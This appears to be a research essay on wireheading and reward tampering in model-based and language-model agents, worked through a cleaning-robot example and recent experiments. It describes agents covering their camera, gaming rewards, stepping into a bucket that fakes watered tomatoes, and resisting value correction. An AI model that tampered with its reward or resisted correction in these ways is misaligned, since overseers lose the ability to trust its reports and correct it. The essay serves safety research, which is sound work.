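This problem also came up in the thread under *Clarifying wireheading terminology*. In reply to the claim that a model-based agent with a current value model rejects wireheading, one commenter pointed out that existing algorithms already judge actions with their current value function. Dreamer and MuZero both do this, so if it were enough to prevent wireheading, both would already be safe.

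The commenter also argued that a current value function could give a high score to a future in which the agent has interfered with its reward. The agent might tamper in order to protect its current values. For example, if the cleaning robot controls the rewards that reach its learning algorithm, it might interfere with the reward program to reinforce what it already values, so that it keeps cleaning. This is reward tampering under the usual definition, but its purpose is different from that of covering the camera.

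A second example involved an agent whose value function starts from the weights of GPT-3, an early large language model. The agent considers typing a command that would make it feel "really really really amazingly good". The commenter expected the value function to rate this plan highly because of what it had learned from text, before the agent had received any reward for it. If the command also led to a large reward and the model predicted that reward accurately, the agent would be even more inclined to type it.

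The commenter objected to calling the problem solved, but didn't conclude that such agents will tamper. A learned value function doesn't generally match the true sum of future rewards, or even the agent's own prediction of that sum, so it might happen to give tampering a low score. The problem might also seldom come up in practice.

According to the reply to the first point, existing algorithms do already use their current value function, but with caveats. The main one is that conventional learners keep retraining that function on the rewards they get after breaking the camera. Another part of the problem, according to the same reply, is the way traditional reinforcement learning explores, which is close to brute force. A separate reply accepted that the content of the value function matters. In its narrower version of the claim, reward or value should be a function of the latent variables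 in the agent's model, rather than a value function that approximates the sum of future rewards.

Dreamer shows that the second half of that sentence matters more than the first. It meets every condition in the first half, since it has a world model, uses its current evaluator, and predicts reward from the latent variables *h* and *z*. But its critic approximates the sum of future rewards, as in a traditional learner. An evaluator would protect the robot if it read the right latent variable and tampered rewards couldn't retrain it. An agent that learns its objective entirely from the reward signal has no obvious way to get such an evaluator.

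### Trash present and trash shown

The robot's reward data don't settle which variable its evaluator will read. Suppose the reward predictor has the simple form

predicted reward = −(a × trash present + b × trash shown)

where "trash present" is the world model's estimate of the number of pieces on the floor and "trash shown" is the number in the picture. While nothing covers the camera, the two numbers are the same. Any weights that add up to 1 then predict every reward perfectly, and they all score cleaning at −20. They disagree about covering the camera and stopping, which scores −50*a*. If *a* is 1 the score is −50, and if *a* is 0 the score is 0. The robot covers the camera when *a* is below 0.4.

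No amount of ordinary cleaning can resolve this ambiguity, which is the same as the one between the distal and proximal hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues note that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was what satisfied people. In the robot's case, the program computes the reward from the picture, so "trash shown" is the correct theory of the observed reward, and any episode in which the two theories predict different rewards will support it.

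One episode with the lens covered is enough to separate them. At each of its five steps, there are ten pieces of trash on the floor and none in the picture, and the reward is 0. Only the weights *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 fit both this episode and the ordinary ones. A larger network could instead learn that trash on the floor counts except when a cloth is over the lens, but it would also give covering the lens a score of 0.

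A robot that starts with *a* = 1 has reason to avoid this episode, because it scores covering at −50 and cleaning at −20. As long as it acts on those scores, it never collects the data that would change them. This protects against tampering much as the Q-learning robot's too-low estimate for covering did, and the same accidents can end it. Dreamer's training deliberately keeps some randomness in the actor's choices, so the robot could try covering by chance. A power cut could also supply the data, since a dark room gives a black picture and a reward of 0 without any action by the robot.

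The robot also would not take precautions against such accidents. It avoids the cloth because it expects the trash to stay on the floor, and it does not foresee how the episode would change its evaluator. The realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues described in 2016 do foresee such changes, which is partly why they preserve their goals.

### Byrnes on what a learned planner pursues

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Steven Byrnes argues that a planner whose evaluator is trained on the reward signal usually pursues something other than that signal. He assumes an agent that learns a world model, a reward model and a value function from experience, and that can't query the true reward function about hypothetical situations. This describes Dreamer and MuZero fairly well, and Byrnes names MuZero as an example.

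Byrnes describes the system as an agent with desires and a demon that edits them, where the demon stands for the learning rule. If the agent gives a situation 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desirability of something to reduce the mismatch. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it chooses what to lower by a crude rule, such as picking whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The whole system may push towards higher reward over time, but the agent makes plans to get whatever the edits have made desirable.

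This is similar to Turner's argument about model-free learners, except that here the designer has built planning into the agent. What the agent plans for is still an open question. Byrnes thinks a robot rewarded by a person with a remote control might or might not want to grab the remote, and calls this a "complicated and interesting question".

Byrnes thinks some writers speak too loosely, as if reinforcement learning agents plan to maximise future reward. His example is *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, the paper with the example of the child choosing a career. A commenter replied that such analyses assume an agent that maximises future reward, so they apply to planners designed to do so, though they may not describe ordinary reinforcement learning agents. Both points seem right. Byrnes's argument is about whether a learned planner fits the premise of the theorems about reward-maximising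 planners, and it does not affect the theorems themselves.

### What gets the credit

An agent can come to want the reward signal itself if the learning rule gives credit to the agent's idea of that signal. Byrnes distinguishes a *weak* wireheading drive, in which the agent prefers higher reward when other things are equal, from a *strong* one, in which it cares only about higher reward. He expects weak drives to be more likely because, even when the agent is thinking about the reward signal as an unexpected reward arrives, it is also thinking about other things, and they get some of the credit.

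Timing affects what gets credit. If credit goes mainly to whatever came slightly before the surprise, the reward signal is unlikely to get much of it, because it arrives at the same time as the surprise. This seems to keep the robot from valuing the number it receives, but it doesn't keep the robot from valuing a black picture or the act of covering the lens, because both come before the reward, just as clearing the floor does.

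Byrnes calls another influence "finders keepers". Once an agent can predict a reward, the reward no longer surprises it, and the learning rule stops making changes. The agent therefore tends to keep using the first good predictor it finds. For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts a reward, and later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. The child doesn't start to crave the brain signals, because candy already predicts the reward and leaves no error to correct.

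Suppose the two weights in the robot's reward predictor start at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The robot learns from each episode once, changing each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the quantity that the weight multiplies. In ordinary episodes it makes no errors, so *b* stays at 0 even though trash shown predicts the reward just as well. Then an accident covers the camera. If the learning rate is such that each covered step removes a fifth of *a*, then *a* falls to about 0.33 after five steps. Later ordinary episodes bring the sum of the weights back to 1, raising both equally because the two counts are equal. The robot ends up with *a* at about 0.66 and *b* at about 0.34.

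| Covered episodes so far | Score for covering, starting from a = 1, b = 0 | Score for covering, starting from a = 0.5, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −25 |
| 1 | −33 | −17 |
| 2 | −22 | −11 |
| 3 | −15 | −7 |

Once the ordinary episodes have restored the weights, cleaning scores −20 every time. The robot that valued trash on the floor from the start changes its preference only after the third accident, while the robot that began with equal weights changes it after the first.

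After one accident, the first robot has something like a weak wireheading drive. It gives some weight to how the picture looks, but cleaning still scores higher. A weak drive can change what the robot does when the task gets harder. If a worn brush let the robot remove only one piece per step, cleaning would score −35 and covering the camera would score −33, so the robot would cover the camera.

The protection from "finders keepers" also assumes that each experience is used only once. Dreamer and MuZero store their experience and train on it repeatedly. If the robot trained repeatedly on both the covered episode and the ordinary ones until it predicted all of them correctly, it would end with *a* = 0 from either starting point. The predictor learned first remains only if it fits all the data or training stops before replacing it.

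Byrnes suggests a third influence, which is that a learning rule may favor simple functions of the senses over functions of abstract understanding, although he says he is unsure how this works. A count of trash in the picture is closer to the raw input than an estimate of the trash on the floor. The robot may therefore learn to value the picture first, and "finders keepers" would then preserve the wrong value.

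Byrnes doesn't treat any of these influences as sufficient. He suggests using interpretability tools to find the reward signal in the agent's world model and fixing its desirability at neutral. He also favours replacing a single learned evaluator with perhaps dozens of learned *assessments*, each predicting one consequence of a plan, and combining them with a simple, readable formula. The cleaning robot could have one assessment for trash on the floor and another for trash in the picture, and its designer could give the second a weight of zero. People could also change the formula without waiting for the robot to learn. But the designer would still need to train the first assessment on something other than the picture.

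He also expects that an agent that knows about the demon will, by default, try to sabotage it, because new desires would interfere with the agent's present ones. The same motive would then lead the agent both to avoid the cloth and to resist legitimate correction.

### People who decline addictive drugs

Byrnes supports the account by comparing the agent to people. He believes that stimulating a certain part of his brain all day with an implanted electrode would feel extremely important and valuable at the time, but he doesn't crave the electrode now. In his terms, his world model accurately predicts the reward, but his value function has not been updated to reflect it. If he tried the electrode, his value function would update and he would be addicted. The same applies to people who decline an addictive drug they have never taken.

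Byrnes argues that the real purpose of a value function is to make the whole agent do what its designers want, not to predict future reward as accurately as possible, as researchers often say. He thinks a perfectly accurate value function would almost guarantee an agent that tries to wirehead, so future programmers may deliberately stop it from becoming too accurate. He considers wireheading plausible but not inevitable, and says he knows of no plan that gives strong reason to rule it out without severely limiting what the AI can do.

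Hibbard made a related point in his remark about meth, but he relied on judging the addicted future by present motives. Byrnes's version has a more specific requirement, a gap between what the agent knows about reward and what it values. People can have this gap because they learn about drugs from reading and conversation, while their cravings depend largely on their own experience.

Dreamer and MuZero have much less room for such a gap because they add the predicted reward signal directly to the score of an imagined future. Suppose the robot has worked during power cuts and its reward predictor has learned that black pictures bring a reward of 0. If its world model also predicts that a cloth makes the picture black, the robot will score covering the camera at 0 without having tried it. A person in that position would know that the drug is pleasant but could still decline it. To copy the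 person, a designer would have to let the world model predict the reward signal as a fact about the world, and give the planner a separate evaluator that doesn't automatically use that prediction as its score.

The human evidence is also mixed, because some people do take the drug. They may be curious, under pressure or prescribed something similar, and some then become addicted. These cases are consistent with Byrnes's account, but they show that it describes how preferences hold up before exposure and gives little assurance about what happens afterwards. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) is even less reassuring. In its example, a learner punished for lying and stealing ends up avoiding only getting caught, so training does bring the evaluator into line with what the reward actually measures.

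### Experiments on built agents

Experiments that let implemented agents tamper with their reward have mostly used model-free learners or language models. Metoyer's review of earlier work lists several. Behzadan and colleagues studied when Q-learning agents in the game Snake develop "addictive" behaviour towards a drug-like reward, and Osei trained a deep Q-network that exploited a sensor to get almost the maximum reward without ever achieving the true objective. Nobody seems to have published a test in which Dreamer or MuZero could cover its own camera and researchers tracked which outcomes its evaluator learned to score highly.

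The closest experiment tests whether a learned evaluator can screen out data that would corrupt it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adds a filter to two standard model-free algorithms. The agent learns a reward model and a value function. When the reward in a new experience differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the agent trains two copies of its networks for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with its *current* reward model and value function. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience.

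When the camera is covered, the cleaning robot with *a* = 1 receives a reward of 0 instead of the −10 it predicted, so the filter starts a check. The copy that learns from the episode begins to cover the camera, which the current evaluator scores at −50. The other copy cleans, which scores −20, so the robot discards the episode. Unlike Dreamer and MuZero, this robot predicts how an experience would change its later behaviour.

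Opryshko and colleagues tested the filter in four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, with ten training runs each. In one gridworld, the intended task was to collect diamonds, but a switch raised the observed reward for rocks to +10. In a robot-control task, a simulated sensor fault gave a bonus for hard contact with the ground at speed. In all seven tasks, agents with the filter did about as well at the intended task as agents trained on the true reward. Agents without the filter learned to exploit the false reward.

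The comparison bears on "finders keepers" because both groups began with the same networks, pretrained on the same data without reward hacking. The agents without the filter had learned about the intended task first, yet they abandoned it when training continued on the new rewards. These agents explore at random and learn model-free, so the result doesn't show what a Dreamer-type agent would do, but it does suggest that early values need active protection if the agent keeps learning.

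In another variant, Opryshko and colleagues removed the filter but stopped training the reward model after pretraining. This worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so freezing a good evaluator can be enough. But the method failed badly where the reward model contained errors. In one run of a robot-control task, the agent's predicted return rose far above what it could achieve, while its true performance collapsed.

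Looking only one training step ahead also failed to prevent reward hacking reliably. By the time a single update changed the agent's behaviour, the reward model and value function already scored the new behaviour favourably. An agent that checks a decision with its current evaluator may therefore be checking too late, and has to examine the experience before the evaluator learns from it.

The filter can protect only values the agent has already learned. It made no difference without pretraining, but 300 steps of pretraining were enough in every run of one gridworld. For the gridworlds, the researchers had to collect the pretraining data in versions of the task where hacking was impossible. For the robot-control tasks, data from random behaviour was enough, because random movements rarely triggered the false rewards. The filter would not help a robot that started with *a* = 0. The robot would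 predict a reward of 0 for the covered camera and receive 0, so it would add the episode to its memory without running a check.

Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator's estimates of the intended return are never wrong by more than ε, the filter rejects any experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε. Covering the camera lowers the robot's intended return by 30, from −20 to −50, so the filter would reject it if the evaluator's errors were below 15. An evaluator that counted the trash shown by the camera would be wrong by 50 when the camera was covered, so the guarantee wouldn't apply.

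The filter can protect bad values as well as good ones. Opryshko and colleagues warn that if the evaluator is badly calibrated at the start, its preferences can become entrenched. If the robot had learned to treat toys as trash and the user then corrected the reward program, learning from the corrected rewards would lead the robot to leave toys on the floor. Its current evaluator would give that a lower score, so the filter would discard the correction.

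One gridworld tests the covered-camera problem most directly. The agent has to water tomatoes, but it can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The filter prevented this only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the tomatoes' real state. A learned model worked in a different gridworld, where the agent pushes a box. In the remaining tasks, the filter compared the two copies using the environment's true dynamics, which a robot in a real room would not have.

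## When the world model is wrong

An agent whose evaluator correctly counts the trash on the floor can still pick a bad plan if its world model wrongly predicts how much trash will be there. Suppose the cleaning robot can push ten pieces of trash under a rug at 5 pieces a step, and its model wrongly predicts that trash under the rug is gone. The robot expects 5 pieces to remain after the first step and none after that, so it scores the plan at −(5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) = −5. Cleaning scores −20, so the robot uses the rug. All ten pieces actually stay in the room, so the true score is −50.

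| Plan | Score under the robot's model | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean at every step | −20 | −20 |
| Push 5 pieces a step under the rug | −5 | −50 |
| Push 1 piece a step under the rug | −35 | −50 |
| Clean in the first step, then stop | −40 | −40 |

This is *model exploitation*, choosing a plan that looks good only because the world model is wrong about its results. It differs from reward tampering because the plan's score comes from a false prediction, made before the robot has moved anything, and not from changing the evaluator or hiding trash from a reward program. If an engineer corrects the prediction about the rug, that plan scores −50 and the robot cleans. A robot that covers its camera to get reward may already predict correctly that the trash will stay on the floor, in which case correcting its model wouldn't change its behavior.

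The error still matters for the claim about model-based agents. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* gives the narrower version of that claim, which is about how to "robustly avoid wireheading". The robot with the rug has the recommended design, because it plans with a model and its evaluator reads a latent variable for trash. Its failure isn't wireheading, so it doesn't directly refute the claim. But that design keeps the robot away from the cloth only if the model correctly predicts what covering the camera does to the trash. If the model wrongly predicted that the trash would disappear, the robot would cover the camera, just as it would with a belief state that loses track of the trash.

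Current world models make errors of this kind. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model, on objects that had just gone out of sight. In one version, the measured probability that the model's prediction still contained the object fell from 0.92 to 0.00 between the first and second 0.27-second prediction steps. The model's video encoder still held the information, but the predictor, which is the part a planner would use, lost it. *MiraBench* (2026) found that hidden objects were also the main weakness of world models for robots. The models failed severely in 87.5 and 66.7 percent of cases on its two measures of this problem, compared with at most 14 percent on its measures of motion.

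### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical definition of the problem. It compares two *transition models*, T and T′, which are rules that give the probability of each next state after each action. One can be the real world and the other the robot's model of it. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under T, with later rewards discounted. The two transition models are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

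J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, reality and the robot's model rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Cleaning scores −20 in both, while pushing five pieces a step under the rug scores −50 in reality and −5 in the model, so the model wrongly ranks pushing above cleaning. The definition adapts one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022, which compares two reward functions in a fixed world.

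The theorems exclude *trivial* transition models, under which every policy has the same value, and pairs of *equivalent* models, which rank all policies in the same order.

The first result is that if the robot can choose among all *non-stationary* policies, which may act differently in the same state at different times, then every pair of transition models that are neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable. The proof blends policies, using the fact that a blend's value is a weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose policy A has a higher value than B in reality, but the two have equal value under the robot's model. Since the model isn't trivial, some policy D has a higher value under it than some policy C. Blending a little of C into A and a little of D into B gives the second blend a higher value under the robot's model, but if the amounts are small enough, the first blend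 still has a higher value in reality.

Many planners use only stationary policies, which have fixed action probabilities for each state. The main theorem also covers these if the set of available policies contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from its own by less than some fixed amount.

The proof compares the direction in which a small change to a policy raises its value fastest under each of the two transition models. If the directions differ, some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, so the policies just before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the open set, the two models must rank all policies in the same order, so they are equivalent. This last step is the hard part. It works because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its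 action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to the whole space.

The theorem still applies if a designer keeps only good policies, because it covers the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one. It also covers the set of nearly deterministic policies.

Short lists of policies are different. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, any reward function has a non-trivial substitute that orders a finite list of policies differently without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions don't guarantee such a substitute for a transition model. Its counterexample has three policies whose order is the same under every transition model. A robot limited to those three policies could never rank them wrongly, so the lack of a guarantee is not a danger. A short list may also happen to avoid the model's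 errors. If the robot could only clean or stand still, its false belief about the rug would do no harm.

### Exploitation and reward hacking

Every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. Given two policies that the world model ranks in the wrong order, we can construct a reward function under which the worse policy scores higher in the real world. We first count how often each policy takes each action in each state of the real world, giving later visits less weight. The reward for an action in a given state is then the worse policy's count minus the better policy's.

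For the robot, the new function would give positive reward for pushing trash under the rug and negative reward for cleaning. A robot with this reward function and a correct model would choose the same plan as the robot with the faulty model, so someone who saw only that choice couldn't tell whether the model or the reward function was at fault.

Reward hacking can also occur without any error in the world model. Suppose one reward function gives a robot a point each time it turns its brush, another gives a point each time it sounds its horn, and the robot can do only one at a time. The two functions rank "always brush" and "always sound the horn" in opposite orders, so they meet the definition of reward hacking. Both rewards depend only on the action, so errors in predicting what happens to the room can't change either score. Better world models therefore can't remove reward hacking in general,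 and a robot with a perfect model would still press the trash into one lump if its reward function counted pieces.

### The safe horizon

A reversed ranking may involve only a tiny difference in value, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a condition that ignores small differences. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if there is a pair of policies where the first is better by more than ε under one model and the second is better by more than ε under the other. The *safe horizon* is the longest planning horizon for which a given model error can't make the models ε-exploitable.

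Let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any single state and action, measured as the share of probability that they place on different next states. For rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the effective horizon *h* = 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.91.

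The formula follows from a bound on how much the value of any one policy can differ between the two models:

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

If the models rank the two policies in opposite orders, each by more than ε, their disagreements about the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so B must be larger than ε. With *h* = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, which equals the tolerance ε.

The required accuracy rises quickly with the horizon. For ε = 1, the largest allowed δ is 1/(*h* − 1)². DreamerV3's γ of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee would require δ below about 1 in 110,000.

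This δ is also a worst case over all states and actions, including those the agent never visits. The robot's model may be perfect everywhere except at the rug, but there it assigns probability 1 to the wrong outcome, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. Testing the model on ordinary rooms wouldn't reveal this error.

### From a reversed pair to a bad choice

The theorems prove that the model ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but the planner may still choose a good one. Suppose the robot can push only one piece under the rug per step. Its model scores doing this at −35 and cleaning once and then stopping at −40, although cleaning once and stopping is actually better. The robot still cleans at every step, because the model scores that at −20.

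The loss can also be small. If both policies in a reversed pair are within ε of the best in the real world, choosing the wrong one loses at most ε. The safe horizon gives a cautious limit on the size of reversals. For two exploitable pairs of models with γ = 0.9, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reports actual reversals of 0.66 and 4.35, compared with upper limits of 8.79 and 8.52. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can see the full state, which isn't true of a robot whose camera can be covered.

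But a planner looks for the plan with the highest score, so it favors plans that its model overestimates. Suppose the robot considers 100 useless plans, each with a true score of −50, and its model has an independent 1 percent chance of scoring any one of them at −5. The chance that at least one scores higher than cleaning is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) describe a planner that exploited an error in a world model. The planner learned to improve its plans inside a fixed model, and one of its tasks was to pick up a cube with a simulated robot arm. One of the models predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grip missed, and the planner used plans that relied on this. More searching couldn't have fixed the problem, because those plans were good according to the model.

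### Shorter plans

One remedy is to plan only a few steps ahead and replan after each action, so that errors have less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses this method and finds only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a jointed pendulum has to swing upright. It suggests that the short horizon and replanning probably explain the result, but doesn't test them separately.

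Neither looking only one step ahead nor replanning stops the robot from using the rug. A robot that looks one step ahead scores the rug at −5 and cleaning at −8, so it chooses the rug. When it plans again, the camera shows five pieces on the floor, as the model predicted. Replanning helps only when the next observation reveals the mistake, as it would if the robot arm had missed the cube. Tampering with the camera removes the observations that would reveal the mistake.

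Short predictions can also cause errors. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on fixed sets of recorded data. Each agent used 100 world models and ended an imagined sequence once the models disagreed too much. In the main version, the cutoff was the highest disagreement found in the recorded data, and sequences often ran for 64 to 512 steps. A stricter version set the cutoff at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data. A third version kept the long sequences but subtracted a strong penalty for disagreement from the reward.

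| Average score | Walking and running, D4RL (12 tasks) | Walking and running, NeoRL (9 tasks) | Handling objects (3 tasks) | Ant in a maze (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long sequences, no penalty | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Sequences stopped early | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| Long sequences, strong penalty | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Stopping early did so much damage because a learned value function had to estimate the rest of each score, and its estimates were far too high. The robot with MuZero's design and a faulty value function had the same problem when it planned only one step ahead.

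These results don't contradict the safe-horizon theorem. Its horizon measures how much distant rewards count, and Ni and colleagues shortened the imagined sequences without reducing the weight on distant rewards. To get the theorem's protection, a designer has to lower γ, which means giving up some long-term planning.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Another remedy lowers the score of plans whose results are uncertain. The designer trains several models on the same data, takes their disagreement *U* as a measure of uncertainty, and has the planner maximise

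predicted reward − λU

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several methods based on this idea, including MOPO, which applies such a penalty, and MOReL, which discourages the agent from entering uncertain regions.

Suppose the robot has five models, four of which score the rug at −5 and one at −50. The average is −14, so without a penalty the robot uses the rug. The standard deviation is 18, and with λ = 1 the penalised score is −32, so it cleans. But if all five models wrongly score the rug at −5, the standard deviation is zero and no value of λ changes the score. This could easily happen if the models learned from the same videos, in which trash pushed under a rug never reappears.

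*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that prediction errors outside the training data usually coincide with high uncertainty, but that poor uncertainty estimates often worsen performance. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, relies on the same connection in a model-free learner, discounting rewards when value estimates or simulated human raters disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent less reward hacking. The method assumes that errors in the reward are bounded by the measured uncertainty, which fails if every rater sees the same tidy floor and gives it the same high mark.

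Penalties also have drawbacks. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that a stronger penalty brought imagined reward closer to the reward in a simulator, but lowered the imagined task reward. In the experiments by Ni and colleagues, strong penalties reduced performance on average, though a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one task with a simulated hopping robot.

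The penalty can also discourage tampering, because a robot that has never touched the cloth should be uncertain about it. Ni and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two slot-machine arms with data on only one. If the penalty is large enough, the agent always chooses the familiar arm, whether the other is better or worse. Such a penalty would therefore keep the robot away from an untried cloth, but also from an untried broom that cleans faster.

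This protection lasts only while tampering remains unfamiliar. Suppose a planner maximises predicted reward, and four of its five models predict a total reward of 0 for covering the camera while the fifth predicts −50. The average is −10 and the standard deviation is 20, so with λ = 1 the plan scores −10 − 20 = −30 and the robot cleans. Then a power cut turns the picture black and brings a reward of 0. If all five models learn from this that black pictures bring 0, the penalty disappears, the plan scores 0, and the robot covers the camera.

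### Correcting the model

The most direct remedy is to try the plans in the real environment and retrain the model on the results. Sommer and Schilling did this with the plans that had failed, and the success rate on the cube task rose from 92.7 to 95.0 percent with one world model and from 85.3 to 93.3 percent with another. Doing nothing already succeeded 56 percent of the time, so these gains are larger than they look. The false grasps became much rarer, but retraining didn't eliminate exploitation.

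New data can correct an error in the world model only if they show what actually happened. If a robot sweeps trash under a rug and nobody lifts the rug, the robot will just collect more videos in which the trash seems to vanish. The robot also has to carry out a bad plan before it can collect data on the result. This does little harm when a robot arm misses a cube, but if a robot locks out its engineers, nobody may be able to retrain it.

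*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) avoids this by having a judge compare imagined sequences before the agent acts on them. The judge picks the sequence that is more physically realistic, not the one that does the task better, because someone judging by success might prefer an agent that reaches its goal by passing through a wall. Most comparisons cover cases where several models disagree. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 judgements raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. Learning a model from scratch was much less efficient. It took about a million judgements, from a program that knew the true dynamics, to match 1,000 observed transitions. A person could correct the rug error if the imagined sequence showed the number of pieces in the room, but probably not if it showed only a picture of a clean floor.

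Correcting the world model helps prevent tampering only if the agent evaluates plans by their predicted effect on the trash. If it evaluates them by the predicted reward signal, a more accurate model would let it tamper more reliably.

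## Experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents are neither clearly model-based nor clearly model-free. Developers usually train them with model-free policy-gradient updates, but many write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning can include predictions, such as what would happen if the agent edited the program that grades it. The same network generates the predictions, evaluates them and selects the action, so a designer has no separate evaluator to inspect or hold fixed.

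If a language model controlled the cleaning robot, it might work out in writing, before its first step, that covering the camera would raise its reward. Like a planner, it would then have discovered the trick by reasoning, without having to stumble on it as the Q-learning robot did.

Training would still work much as it does for other model-free learners. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common method for language models, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. If the model cleans in three attempts, scoring −20 each time, and covers the camera in one, scoring 0, the average is −15. Covering scores 15 points above the average and cleaning 5 below, so the update makes covering more likely, along with the reasoning that led to it. Once the model covers the camera in every attempt in a group, the scores are all equal, and comparing them no longer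 changes its behaviour.

Studies of language-model agents often report a single rate that covers all kinds of reward hacking, but only reward tampering bears directly on the claim about model-based agents. An agent tampers if it rewrites the grader to accept any answer. Copying a leaked answer key is also reward hacking, but it isn't tampering because it leaves the grader unchanged.

### Gridworlds in text

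In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. They tested four models without further training: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which (Thinking) reasons at length before it answers. Each model played 100 episodes over 5 random seeds in every environment, with at most 50 steps per episode. Çağatan and Zhao recorded an observed reward and a *hidden* reward, which measures performance on the intended task.

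Of the nine environments, only Tomato Watering lets an agent tamper with the reward process. Opryshko and colleagues also tested their filter on this task. Stepping into the bucket makes every tomato look watered, which is input tampering.

| Model in Tomato Watering | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
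| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Highest possible (approximate) | 55 | 15 |

Three of the models evidently spent some time in the bucket, but it is hard to say why. The prompt gave each model the grid, the symbol for the agent, the four possible moves and its last few observations and actions. Çağatan and Zhao left out any mention of an objective or reward so that the models would explore and not just act out safe behaviour they had read about. But a model that doesn't know it gets points for tomatoes that look watered can't be stepping into the bucket for the points, unless it recognises the game from its training data. GPT-5-mini also collected only about a quarter of the possible observed reward, whereas an agent trying to tamper would presumably have gone to the bucket and stayed there.

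Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed and hidden rewards were equal in all five seeds, so it apparently never used the bucket. But it watered few tomatoes compared with the maximum and may not have known what the bucket did, so this result doesn't show that it chose not to tamper.

A good score was misleading in another environment, Safe Interruptibility, where an agent should not avoid or disable a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden reward, about as high as possible, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. It walked into the tile, was interrupted, and concluded that the item "must have been picked up". A model that understood the tile might have behaved differently.

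Çağatan and Zhao used Boat Race, in which an agent should complete laps of a track, to test whether the failures occurred because the prompt didn't state the objective. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that the prompt is not the main cause, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without that instruction. But that comparison is between two different models, and the 31-point gain from stating the goal suggests that the prompt matters a good deal. Nobody ran the same check in Tomato Watering.

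### What further training did to the gap

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four smaller models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their four environments did not include Tomato Watering, so this part of the work concerns reward hacking without tampering.

In Absent Supervisor, the agent loses observed reward for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of −50 and a hidden reward of −56. After training, two of its three runs reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden. The 14-billion-parameter model went from −62.5 on both measures to about 40 observed and 25 hidden, in a run that ended before training had settled. In these runs, the gap between observed and hidden reward grew to about 15 points for both models.

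In Boat Race, the agent gets reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and it can collect this reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth over one tile. The two larger models learned to do this. Their observed reward rose to about 22 while their hidden reward ended near 0, far below the roughly 50 that an agent gets for completing laps.

The hidden rewards in these runs ended well above their starting values, probably because the untrained models could hardly play at all, so Çağatan and Zhao's conclusion that training fails to improve hidden performance is too strong. The widening gap is better supported, and they attribute it to the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid finds the shortcut at once, so it never tries the safe route that training would have to reinforce. Rewarding individual steps more precisely didn't help, and neither did a longer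 record of past moves or a bonus for random choices. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome.

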